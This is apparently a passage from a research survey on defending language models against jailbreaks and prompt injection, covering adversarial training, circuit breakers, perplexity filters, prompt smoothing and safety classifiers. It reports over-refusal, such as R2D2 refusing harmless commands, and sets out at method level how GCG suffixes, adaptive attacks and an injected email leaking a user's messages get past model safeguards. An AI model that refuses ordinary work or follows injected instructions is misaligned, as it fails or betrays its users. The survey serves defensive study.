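In image recognition, even strong adversarial training uses fewer than ten gradient steps to build each attack, according to Jain and colleagues. A gradient step takes about as much computation as a training step, so ten of them make training take roughly eleven times as much computation, which is a large increase but often feasible. A full GCG search, by contrast, takes about 256,500 model evaluations for a single request.

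Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a type of data-centre chip. If a developer fine-tunes such a model for 500 steps and wants eight fresh suffixes at each step, the searches take

500 × 8 × 20 minutes = 80,000 minutes ≈ 1,333 GPU-hours.

That is almost a week on eight A100s, before any training. Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, used the same number of steps and attacks per step but finished in 16 hours on eight A100s, because it improved a pool of old suffixes instead of starting each one from scratch.

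Even 1,333 GPU-hours is affordable for one small model, at less than $3,000 if a GPU-hour is assumed to cost $2. But a model with a hundred times as many parameters needs roughly a hundred times as much computation for each evaluation, and 4,000 suffixes is a small training set. A developer would probably also have to repeat the training several times to get it right. *LJ-Bench* (March 2026), a benchmark of requests related to US crime, still described adversarial training as costly for models with tens of billions of parameters.

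Faster attacks have removed much of this computation. Xhonneux and colleagues shifted the numerical vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, much as the soft-token attack does, so their attack could follow the gradient as it would with an image. Each attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. One update of the model's weights took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568, though the two methods also used different batch sizes. In July 2026, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reduced the computation further by training fewer parameters and running the attack on a smaller copy of the model, but it tested only classifiers.

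Adversarial training with GCG itself may also need less compute than the early estimates suggested. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models as classifiers, for example to recognise spam. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

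Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used their data to calculate how much computation a spam classifier needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10%. Including the searches, this was about 0.3% of pre-training computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters. Doubling a model's size increased the computation needed by only about half. These figures probably understate what a chatbot would need, because the training attacks ran for at most 64 steps, compared with 500 in the 2023 suffix attacks, and a spam classifier only has to choose between two labels. The larger models also trained for fewer rounds, which may make the trend look better than it is. Still, the figures give little support to the argument that a company able to pre-train a large model could not afford to attack it during fine-tuning.

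A better version of the argument about computation compares how much attackers and defenders gain from using more. When Howe and colleagues doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same 2% success rate with less than double the effort. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think defence could eventually win on large enough models. Their attacker searched directly on the defended model. Someone who transfers a suffix from a surrogate can't do that, so the defender may fare better against transferred attacks.

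### Human-written prompts as a substitute

Jain and colleagues tried a substitute that takes less compute, mixing human-written harmful prompts into the fine-tuning data. Suffix attacks still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time, and the model became somewhat less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with reference answers, fell from 48.5% to 45.0%.

The researchers also tried a variant that trained the model towards the refusal and away from a harmful answer in the dataset. When a fifth of the training prompts were harmful, the model responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". They reduced the share to 10% and then 5%, but the model still repeated a single token for almost every prompt. They did not report the model's robustness because it was practically unusable.

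The loss function may have caused this failure. Training away from an answer with probability p means increasing −log p, which has no upper limit. Cutting p from 1 to 0.01 raises this term by 4.6, and cutting it to 0.0001 adds another 4.6, although the second cut makes almost no practical difference. Training can therefore keep increasing the term long after the harmful answer has become rare, while damaging everything else the model has learned. Later methods limit this effect. R2D2 minimises −log(1 − p), which is already close to zero when p is 0.01, and Xhonneux and colleagues nearly switch off each part of their loss once it passes a cutoff.

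### Lower performance and over-refusal

Jain and colleagues report that adversarial training of image classifiers generally involves a strong trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. For chatbots, it is also unclear what an attack on a harmless request should try to achieve, because the request should get a normal answer with or without a suffix. Image classifiers don't have this problem. Every image has a correct label, so a classifier can train on an attacked version of every image. If only harmful requests are attacked during training, a chatbot can minimise the loss by refusing everything.

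Developers can reduce refusals of harmless requests by adding such requests to the training data, as R2D2 does, but the model may still respond to a request's phrasing rather than its harm. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but answered both when they began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

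Standard ability tests had not detected R2D2's over-refusal because they usually leave out the chat template, and without it the model behaved less like a chatbot and refused less. When Xhonneux and colleagues used the template and asked 40 harmless questions phrased as commands, models trained on their vector attacks refused far fewer than R2D2 did, so over-refusal as severe as R2D2's is avoidable.

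The trade-off between robustness and capability remained. The same team trained seven versions of Gemma, a small open model, with different settings, and stronger training attacks generally made the model more robust but less capable. The version at one extreme was highly robust but had no useful ability left, while the version at the other was slightly more capable than the original but less robust. Howe and colleagues found that their classifiers' accuracy on unattacked examples usually stayed the same or improved, but a chatbot has many more abilities to preserve than a spam classifier.

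More recent defences treat performance on harmless requests as a constraint from the start. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe the defender's task as minimising harmful behaviour while keeping that performance above a set level. They also penalise drift from the original model to limit over-refusal. This lets developers choose a point on the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

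### Attacks unlike the training attack

A model trained against one attack may remain vulnerable to others. Howe and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes against GCG suffixes, then changing the attack. The training also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker method of building suffixes. When the attack string was inserted 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more. When the string came at the start, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

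Training against a weak attack helped little against a strong one. In the same data, Canale found that no classifier trained on random strings of tokens met the 10% target against GCG. The lowest attack success rates ranged from 15% to 35%, depending on the task.

With chatbots, the bigger difference is between attacks that use gibberish and attacks that use ordinary language. Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including those in which a language model writes the prompts, and they suggest training on several kinds of attack at once. This is feasible, but each new kind requires more training, and the developer has to know about it in advance.

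Attackers also tend to use whichever attack takes the least computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation different attacks needed against Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest model was well protected against GCG but nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to JailBroken, which needs much less computation. A developer who trains only against GCG may leave the model open to these easier attacks. This objection has held up better than the objection that adversarial training takes too much computation, because a faster way to generate one type of attack for training does not supply examples of the others.

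### No limit on what an attacker can send

For images, the set of allowed changes T(x) has a natural definition. An attacker who wants a picture to look unchanged can alter it only slightly, so T(x) contains every change smaller than some limit ε. This gives adversarial training the clear aim of keeping the classifier's output stable within that region. But as Jain and colleagues note, people do not check the text sent to a chatbot, so an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. The prompt can be strange, and as long as the model's context window allows. They propose defining attackers by how much computation they can use instead.

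According to Mazeika and colleagues, adversarial training makes an image classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, whereas a chatbot has to avoid certain outputs whatever the input. That is a much larger task, and no finite set of training attacks can cover it.

The vector attacks are again limited, because Xhonneux and colleagues allow each token's vector to move only a short distance. This limit makes training manageable, but real attackers do not have to stay within it, so only experiments can show whether the protection also works against them. In this study it did work against GCG, and models that resisted the vector attacks better also resisted GCG better. The correlation was 0.99, although the reported p-value implies that it came from only four models.

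The evidence also comes from small models. Xhonneux and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and lacked the computing power to test models with 70 billion. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) used six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

### What the companies have disclosed

The reasons given so far come from researchers, mostly at universities and non-profit organisations. These reasons explain why a company might avoid adversarial training, but they don't establish why any particular company did. A company may also have tried it privately and dropped it.

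A result Anthropic published on many-shot jailbreaking comes closer to a documented reason. In this 2024 attack, the prompt contains a long series of invented dialogues where an assistant gives harmful answers. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* attributes the attack's success to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without further training. Anthropic tried fine-tuning a model to refuse these prompts, but the trade publication Verdict reported that this only delayed the jailbreak, because an attacker could add more dialogues until it worked again. Classifying or modifying the prompt before the model read it was more effective.

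This is a developer's own evidence for preferring filters to further training against one attack, and it illustrates the problem of unlimited inputs. The fine-tuning did not search for new attacks as the model changed, so this was not a test of adversarial training in the strict sense. The training still had some use. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that fine-tuning and cleaning up the input each made the attack incrementally less effective.

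OpenAI's stated reasons for adopting deliberative alignment and safe-completions concern the weaknesses of ordinary refusal training. They are not reasons to reject adversarial training, which a developer could combine with either method.

Howe and colleagues, by contrast, call adversarial training "industry-standard" and write that companies usually train public models on attacked examples. They do not name a company that does so, and their description is much more plausible if "adversarial training" is meant in the loose sense than in the strict one. OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra's robustness training do not show which sense applies.

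## What does adversarial training achieve, and where is it used now?

Adversarial training makes small open models much harder to jailbreak with suffixes, even when the attacker searches for them directly on the defended model. It protects less well against attacks written in ordinary language, and attackers who adapt to it can regain much of their earlier success. Its clearest use in the companies' published accounts is against prompt injection, which is a different problem from jailbreaking.

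### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) together with HarmBench in 2024. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks, each pairing a harmful request and suffix with the target opening that the suffix should produce. Training repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Pick eight attacks from the pool at random.
2. Improve each of them with five GCG updates on the current model.
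3. Adjust the model's weights so that the target openings become less likely and a refusal becomes more likely.
4. Every 50 rounds, restart a fifth of the attacks from scratch to keep the pool varied.

The loss in the third step is

L = −log(1 − p_target) − log p_refusal + L_chat,

where p_target is the probability of the target opening, p_refusal is the probability of a fixed refusal, and L_chat is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations. Suppose a suffix has raised p_target to 0.5 and lowered p_refusal to 0.1. The first two terms are then 0.69 and 2.30. If training brings the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the terms fall to 0.01 and 0.11.

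The pool kept training down to 16 hours on eight A100s. The run needs 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 GCG updates, while 4,000 full searches of 500 updates each would need two million. Each attack in the pool gets only about 111 updates on average, so most training suffixes are less well optimised than those from a full search, but they keep changing as the model changes.

GCG, the attack that R2D2 trains against, succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, both of which had careful refusal training. Over a wider set of attacks, however, the average success rate was lower against both Llama models than against the R2D2 model, whose gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as the language-model attack PAIR.

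R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a comparison model built on the same base model scored 6.5. The real gap may be larger, because the same comparison model scored 7.6 in a later study. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 also refused many harmless commands.

When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG on the R2D2 model, the search could not make the target opening likely. An effective suffix may still exist, because training can also make the gradient a worse guide for the search. Other researchers later broke R2D2 with an adaptive attack.

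### Attacking vectors and activations

The cheaper methods skip the search over tokens and change the numbers inside the model. In continuous adversarial training, Xhonneux and colleagues add a shift δ to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and update it with

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(harmful answer | request + δ)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change. If the gradients for two of the numbers are 0.3 and −2.0, and α is 0.01, the first number rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.01. The program takes ten such steps and caps each token's total shift at 5% to 10% of the typical size of a token's vector. The model then trains to refuse despite the shift.

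The researchers tried two versions. CAT mixes in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. CAPO doesn't need them because its preference loss, which is similar to DPO's, penalises drift from the original model. With CAPO, the small open model Phi-3-mini resisted GCG, PAIR and a third attack, AutoDAN, on all 40 test requests. With only 40 requests, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 9%. Even so, the protection clearly carried over to attacks in real text, since the training attacks shifted vectors and used no suffixes.

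When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but without the attacks, its robustness did not improve. This is good evidence that the gains came from the attacks and not from additional refusal training. Training with single-step attacks worked about as well as training with ten-step attacks, though it reduced usefulness slightly more, so the method could require even less compute.

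Latent adversarial training attacks the model's internal activations rather than its prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the activations at four layers spread through the network, limiting the size of the change at each. They chose the changes that made a particular harmful answer most likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway. They hoped that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so that one change there could have the same effect as many different prompts.

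They compared this method with refusal training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to refuse. Both methods used pairs of harmful and harmless answers. The latent version also included attacks on the token vectors, so the results do not isolate the effect of the deeper attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Further refusal training | With vector and latent attacks |
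|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training accounted for most of the reduction in GCG's success rate, and adversarial training removed most of the remaining successes. Refusal training alone made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR. Adversarial training reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training left it unchanged. The attack success rates are all probably too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers and estimated that, in some cases, most of the "successes" recorded by their automated judge were false. They also jailbroke their most robust Llama 3 models by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

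In an experiment on Llama 2, latent training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The number of passes doesn't account for how many the hardware can run in parallel. The same caveat applies to the large savings reported for continuous training. Both methods therefore need much less compute than R2D2, but the savings are smaller than the most quoted figures.

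### Removing the refusal direction during training

If jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction, a developer could weaken it during training without searching for an attack. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) first checked whether jailbreaks do work this way. They studied prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates that had jailbroken three open models. All four attacks moved the models' activations against the refusal direction far more than expected by chance. When the researchers reset that part of the activations to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. This is stronger evidence that attacks depend on the refusal direction than the correlation with suffix push, because the researchers intervened on the direction and observed the effect on the answers.

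Their training method, ReFAT, works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, compute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. Remove that direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests, chosen at random.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, and to answer harmless requests normally.

The model has to learn other ways of recognising harm because the most obvious signal is sometimes missing. Recomputing the refusal direction matters because training changes how the model represents refusal. ReFAT is adversarial training because its attack targets the current model, but it uses a simple subtraction instead of a search. It adds only about half a forward pass to each training step.

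Yu and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison with refusal training, using a control trained on the same refusal data as ReFAT but without removing the refusal direction. They tested each model on 400 harmful requests, running GCG directly on that model, and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges.

| GCG success rate | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
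| Refusal training | 28.3% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 22.7% | not tested |
| Continuous (CAT) | 11.8% | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Latent | 9.1% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 16.6% | 11.6% |

Refusal training cut Gemma's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 28.7% to 5.1%, but GCG suffix attacks still succeeded more than half the time. On Llama, adding a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers by about 23 percentage points after refusal training and by about 6 after ReFAT, a form of adversarial training. Refusal training alone therefore did little to help these models resist suffixes, while every form of adversarial training helped at least somewhat.

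This appears to contradict the result of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose refusal training cut GCG's success on the same Llama model by four-fifths. The loss functions may explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues trained the model only to imitate refusals, while Sheshadri and colleagues also trained it away from harmful answers. The studies also used different data and judges, so this explanation is only plausible.

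The methods also differed in over-refusal. On Mistral, R2D2 reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered from 92.4% to 80.0%. ReFAT reduced it to 88.4%, the same as refusal training.

ReFAT was also the only method that effectively resisted direct removal of the refusal direction, which is unsurprising because it trains on that attack. Some of the suffixes that still worked made Llama answer in Italian or in slang. The researchers computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. This defence, too, failed on inputs unlike those in its training.

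### Short suffixes protect against longer ones

A developer who trains on real suffixes must choose how long to make them. Longer suffixes are stronger attacks but take more time and memory to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues found in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (NeurIPS, 2025) that the training suffixes can be much shorter than the attacks they protect against.

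Their result depends on the ratio

√M_test / M_train,

where M_train is the length of the suffixes in training and M_test is the length of those the attacker uses. For a constant ratio, the necessary training length grows only with the square root of the attack length. For example, training on 20 tokens and facing 80 gives a ratio of about 0.45, and so does training on 40 tokens and facing 320. Doubling the training length therefore offsets a fourfold increase in the attack length. The rule describes how the lengths grow together. It does not imply that 11-token training makes a model safe from 120-token suffixes just because 11 is about the square root of 120.

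Fu and colleagues proved their result for a much simpler model than a chatbot. The model has a single layer and learns a linear relationship from examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters some extra examples at the end. Under certain assumptions about the size of the attack, the upper bound on the trained model's error contains a term that grows with the fourth power of the ratio. This bound limits how large the error can be but does not predict the actual error, so we can infer little about real chatbots from the theory alone.

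The researchers therefore trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with the ratio for every model, with a correlation above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% at all lengths tested. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

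The relationship was weaker for other attacks. For two suffix methods that GCG training had not covered, it was clear on only some of the models. Two other attacks almost never succeeded after training, so there was little variation to explain. Training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. Longer training suffixes evidently strengthen the existing protection but don't extend it to other kinds of attack. Training also made all the models less useful, although they still did about as well as an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, or better.

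### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers try to stop a harmful answer without training on attacks or teaching the model to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that there are too many possible attacks to train against, but that all of them have to lead to a harmful answer. Their method therefore changes the activations that the model uses to produce such answers. (Andy Zou, the first author, also led the 2023 suffix study.)

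Training uses a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones, and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. For harmful text it minimises

max(0, cos(a_original, a_new)),

where a_original and a_new are the activations of the two models. The cosine is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), an activation of (4, −3) brings the loss to zero, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. For harmless text, training minimises the distance between the two activations, which keeps the model's ordinary abilities intact. A model that starts a harmful answer should then lose the thread and produce a refusal or nonsense.

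A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations that need changing, so the researchers deleted the harmful requests from the training set and kept the harmful answers. This also addresses shallow refusals, because training covers the whole answer and not just its opening.

Zou and colleagues compared an ordinary refusal-trained Mistral model with R2D2 and with the same Mistral model after circuit-breaker training. They also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after circuit-breaker training.

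| Attack | Mistral, refusal-trained | R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, refusal-trained | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised token vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

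R2D2 was still the better defence against GCG on Mistral, but circuit breakers were far better against attacks that R2D2 had not been trained on. The refusal-trained Mistral is a weak baseline, since it complied with more than half of the plain harmful requests. Circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3, a fairer baseline, from 44.5% to 2.5%, with almost no loss on standard tests of ability.

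Some of this apparent robustness came from testing with too weak an attack. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that a few simple changes to the attack on token vectors raised its success rate to 100%. The attack requires the model's weights, so it would not work through a chat window, and Schwinn cautions that the finding may not carry over directly to realistic attacks. But it shows that harmful answers could still be recovered from the model.

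These figures also depend heavily on the test. GCG's success rate on the original Llama 3 model was 44.5% in this study, 27.1% in Yu and colleagues' and 19.7% in Sheshadri and colleagues'. So a defence that cuts the success rate to 5% in one study may be no better than one that cuts it to 10% in another.

### How prompt injection differs from jailbreaking

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants content that the developer's policy forbids, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks Gemini to summarise their unread emails. An attacker has sent an email with hidden instructions that make the model forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

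The correct response also differs, because a chatbot should refuse a jailbroken request but ignore an injected instruction and continue with the user's task. This makes prompt injection a more convenient target for adversarial training. Success is easy to check automatically, and the developer can often get a correct answer to train on by giving the model the same task without the injection. No one has to decide how much detail about a dangerous subject is too much. This may be one reason companies have described adversarial training in more detail for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, although they don't give this reason.

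### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that automated methods had found. Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. They then ran several attack programs to produce thousands of injections that made a model leak private information. To get correct answers, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini on these examples without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning.

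Google uses "adversarial training" loosely, to mean any training on adversarial data. It fine-tuned Gemini on a dataset prepared in advance, so the attacks did not change at every training step as they do in R2D2. But Google also runs its attack programs continuously on new versions of Gemini, so attack and training alternate from one version to the next.

The researchers then ran new attacks directly on Gemini 2.5 and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0. The attacker tried to obtain the user's passport number through an email tool, which was in the training data, or a calendar tool, which was not.

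| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens, much like a GCG suffix, while the other two methods write ordinary language. Training nearly eliminated successful Beam Search attacks, even with a tool it had not covered, but TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. The same pattern appeared in the small open models, so it also extends to a leading commercial one. The two Gemini versions differ in many other ways, so the training may not account for the whole change. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to persuade in ordinary language, which would hide some of the training's benefit.

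Another test measured transfer between versions, using tools that were not in the training data. Injections optimised on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at this test. Gemini 2.5 is more resistant to reused attacks, but an attacker who can query it can succeed much more often.

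The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's usefulness, judging by its rank among the top models on a public leaderboard of user preferences. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not have to make a model worse at other tasks, contrary to much earlier research. They treat it as one layer of protection and don't claim it makes Gemini immune.

OpenAI has also trained its browser agent on prompt injections that an automated attacker found, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. The agent reads web pages and acts on them for the user.

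### Meta-SecAlign

Meta took an approach closer to ordinary refusal training. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained open models on simple injections prepared in advance, without running an attack program during training. In a typical example, the user asks for a recipe, and the accompanying data contain the name of a dish followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The researchers used DPO to train the models to prefer the recipe over an answer about yoga.

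An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the data. Models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of tool use, compared with 84.5% when the researchers put about half of the injections at the beginning. The failure resembles R2D2's refusal of harmless commands, since in both cases the model had learned a superficial feature of the training attacks.

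Meta-SecAlign shows how much protection training on fixed examples can give. On one set of tests, it cut the success rate of simple injections on the 70B model from 95.7% to 0.5%. When Chen and colleagues ran GCG directly on the model, the attack's success rate fell from 98.1% to 47.1%. On the 8B model, GCG's success rate fell from 87.0% to 20.7%. The training evidently gave some protection against optimised suffixes, but the results for simple injections alone would have made the problem look almost solved. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not cover jailbreaks and that prompt injection remains unsolved.

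Stronger attacks have since removed the remaining protection. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested their own attack algorithms, starting from more than 30 published ones. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after automatic tuning. The agents had developed it on three unrelated open models and a different task, so they had not tailored it to this defence.

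The researchers ran the algorithm directly on Meta-SecAlign with full access to its weights, so this was not a transfer attack. The injections also only had to make the model output one particular word, which is easier than making it complete a long harmful task. But the result makes a low GCG success rate weaker evidence of robustness than it was in 2024, since AI agents can now find better attack algorithms with little human effort. *Claudini* argues that developers should treat such automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

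## What do filters and classifiers around the model add?

A developer can also check the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. The earliest checks aimed at suffixes relied on the fact that GCG's strings look nothing like ordinary writing and that many of them stop working when a few characters change. Later checks screen for harmful content instead, regardless of how the attacker obtained it.

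### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | tokens before it)).

A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold. Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and 10,000 if it gives every token a probability of one in 10,000, as it might for gibberish.

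Ordinary words in a prompt lower its average perplexity, which can hide an adversarial suffix from a filter that scores the whole prompt. Suppose a 60-token request has a perplexity of 10 and is followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity over all 80 tokens is only about 56, so the prompt might pass for a clumsily worded question. A windowed filter scores the prompt in short chunks and uses the highest score, which here is 10,000.

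Jain and colleagues tested basic and windowed perplexity filters against GCG suffixes in 2023, using five open models and ten-token windows. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so every harmful request without a suffix passed the filter and was left for the model to refuse. With suffixes attached, 1% of the prompts passed the basic filter on one model and none did on the other four. The windowed filter caught every prompt with a suffix. But the basic filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed one 8.9%. These are too many for a chatbot to reject, so the researchers suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead.

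Jain and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, searching for suffixes that had low perplexity and made the target opening likely, but these goals conflicted. At the strongest setting that still worked better than no suffix, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. An image attack would have met both goals easily, and they warned that better text optimisers might too.

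Attackers could evade perplexity filters by writing in ordinary language instead of building better optimisers. In 2025 Shi and colleagues put a perplexity filter on the retrieved text that Gemini 2.0 reads, and set it to flag 1% of harmless text. The best prompt injection still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The filter worked extremely well against Beam Search's random-looking tokens, but poorly against attacks written as normal sentences. It is also hard to choose a threshold that suits all users, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

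### Rewriting the prompt

Another option is to destroy the suffix without detecting it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model.

| Model | Success with suffix | After paraphrasing | Plain request, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing the prompt needs refusal training to work as a defence, because it turns the attack back into a plain request that the model must still refuse. Vicuna usually refused these requests, but Alpaca hardly ever did. Alpaca's small improvement came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

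Paraphrasing prompts also made ordinary answers worse. Performance on AlpacaEval fell by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco, partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of rewording it. Shi and colleagues saw no loss of quality in email summaries, though they suspected their prompts were too simple to reveal one. Paraphrasing gave Gemini only marginal protection against injections. It also adds a delay, because the model can't start until the paraphrase is ready, whereas a classifier can run alongside the model.

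A milder method tries to break up the token combinations that a suffix relies on by splitting words into smaller tokens than usual. On Vicuna, this cut the suffixes' success rate from 79% to 52% but raised compliance with harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%. Refusal training had apparently taught the model to recognise harmful requests mainly when they were tokenised normally.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, made use of how fragile suffixes are. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could bring its success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 below 1%, depending on the kind of change. Their defence works as follows:

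1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a random share of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy, and judge whether each answer is harmful.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the answers on the winning side.

The vote matters because a single altered copy may still carry a working suffix. If each copy has an independent 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, a majority of five copies will be harmful about 6% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 1%, but running eleven copies takes about eleven times as much computation. Since a suffix's location isn't known in advance, the defence has to add typing errors throughout every prompt, including harmless ones. Robey and colleagues report a modest loss of ordinary performance, and resistance to a version of GCG adapted to the defence.

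Their mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. This assumption is reasonable for many GCG suffixes but poor for English sentences, which a model can read despite a few typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character changes as only moderately protective against PAIR's fluent prompts. It proposes altering the copies without changing their meaning.

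A fluent jailbreak escapes perplexity filters, paraphrasing and random changes largely because it relies on the prompt's meaning, for example a false story about why the user needs the information. Such a prompt has normal perplexity, a good paraphrase keeps the story, and scattered typos leave it readable.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

A safeguard classifier labels text based on its meaning. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which introduces an open classifier for reviewing conversations, divides its predecessors into two groups. Older ones such as Llama Guard have a built-in list of harms, while newer ones such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard apply the policy the developer writes in the prompt. Many models now score above 95% on several public safety benchmarks, so these benchmarks no longer distinguish them well.

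Anthropic designed its classifiers for a narrower purpose. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a field, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reason that someone without expertise would need many detailed and reliable answers to build such a weapon, so an occasional lucky success is much less dangerous than a method that always works. They trained the classifiers in these steps:

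1. Write a constitution, a list of rules that describes both forbidden and permitted content. Purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, while explaining school chemistry is allowed.
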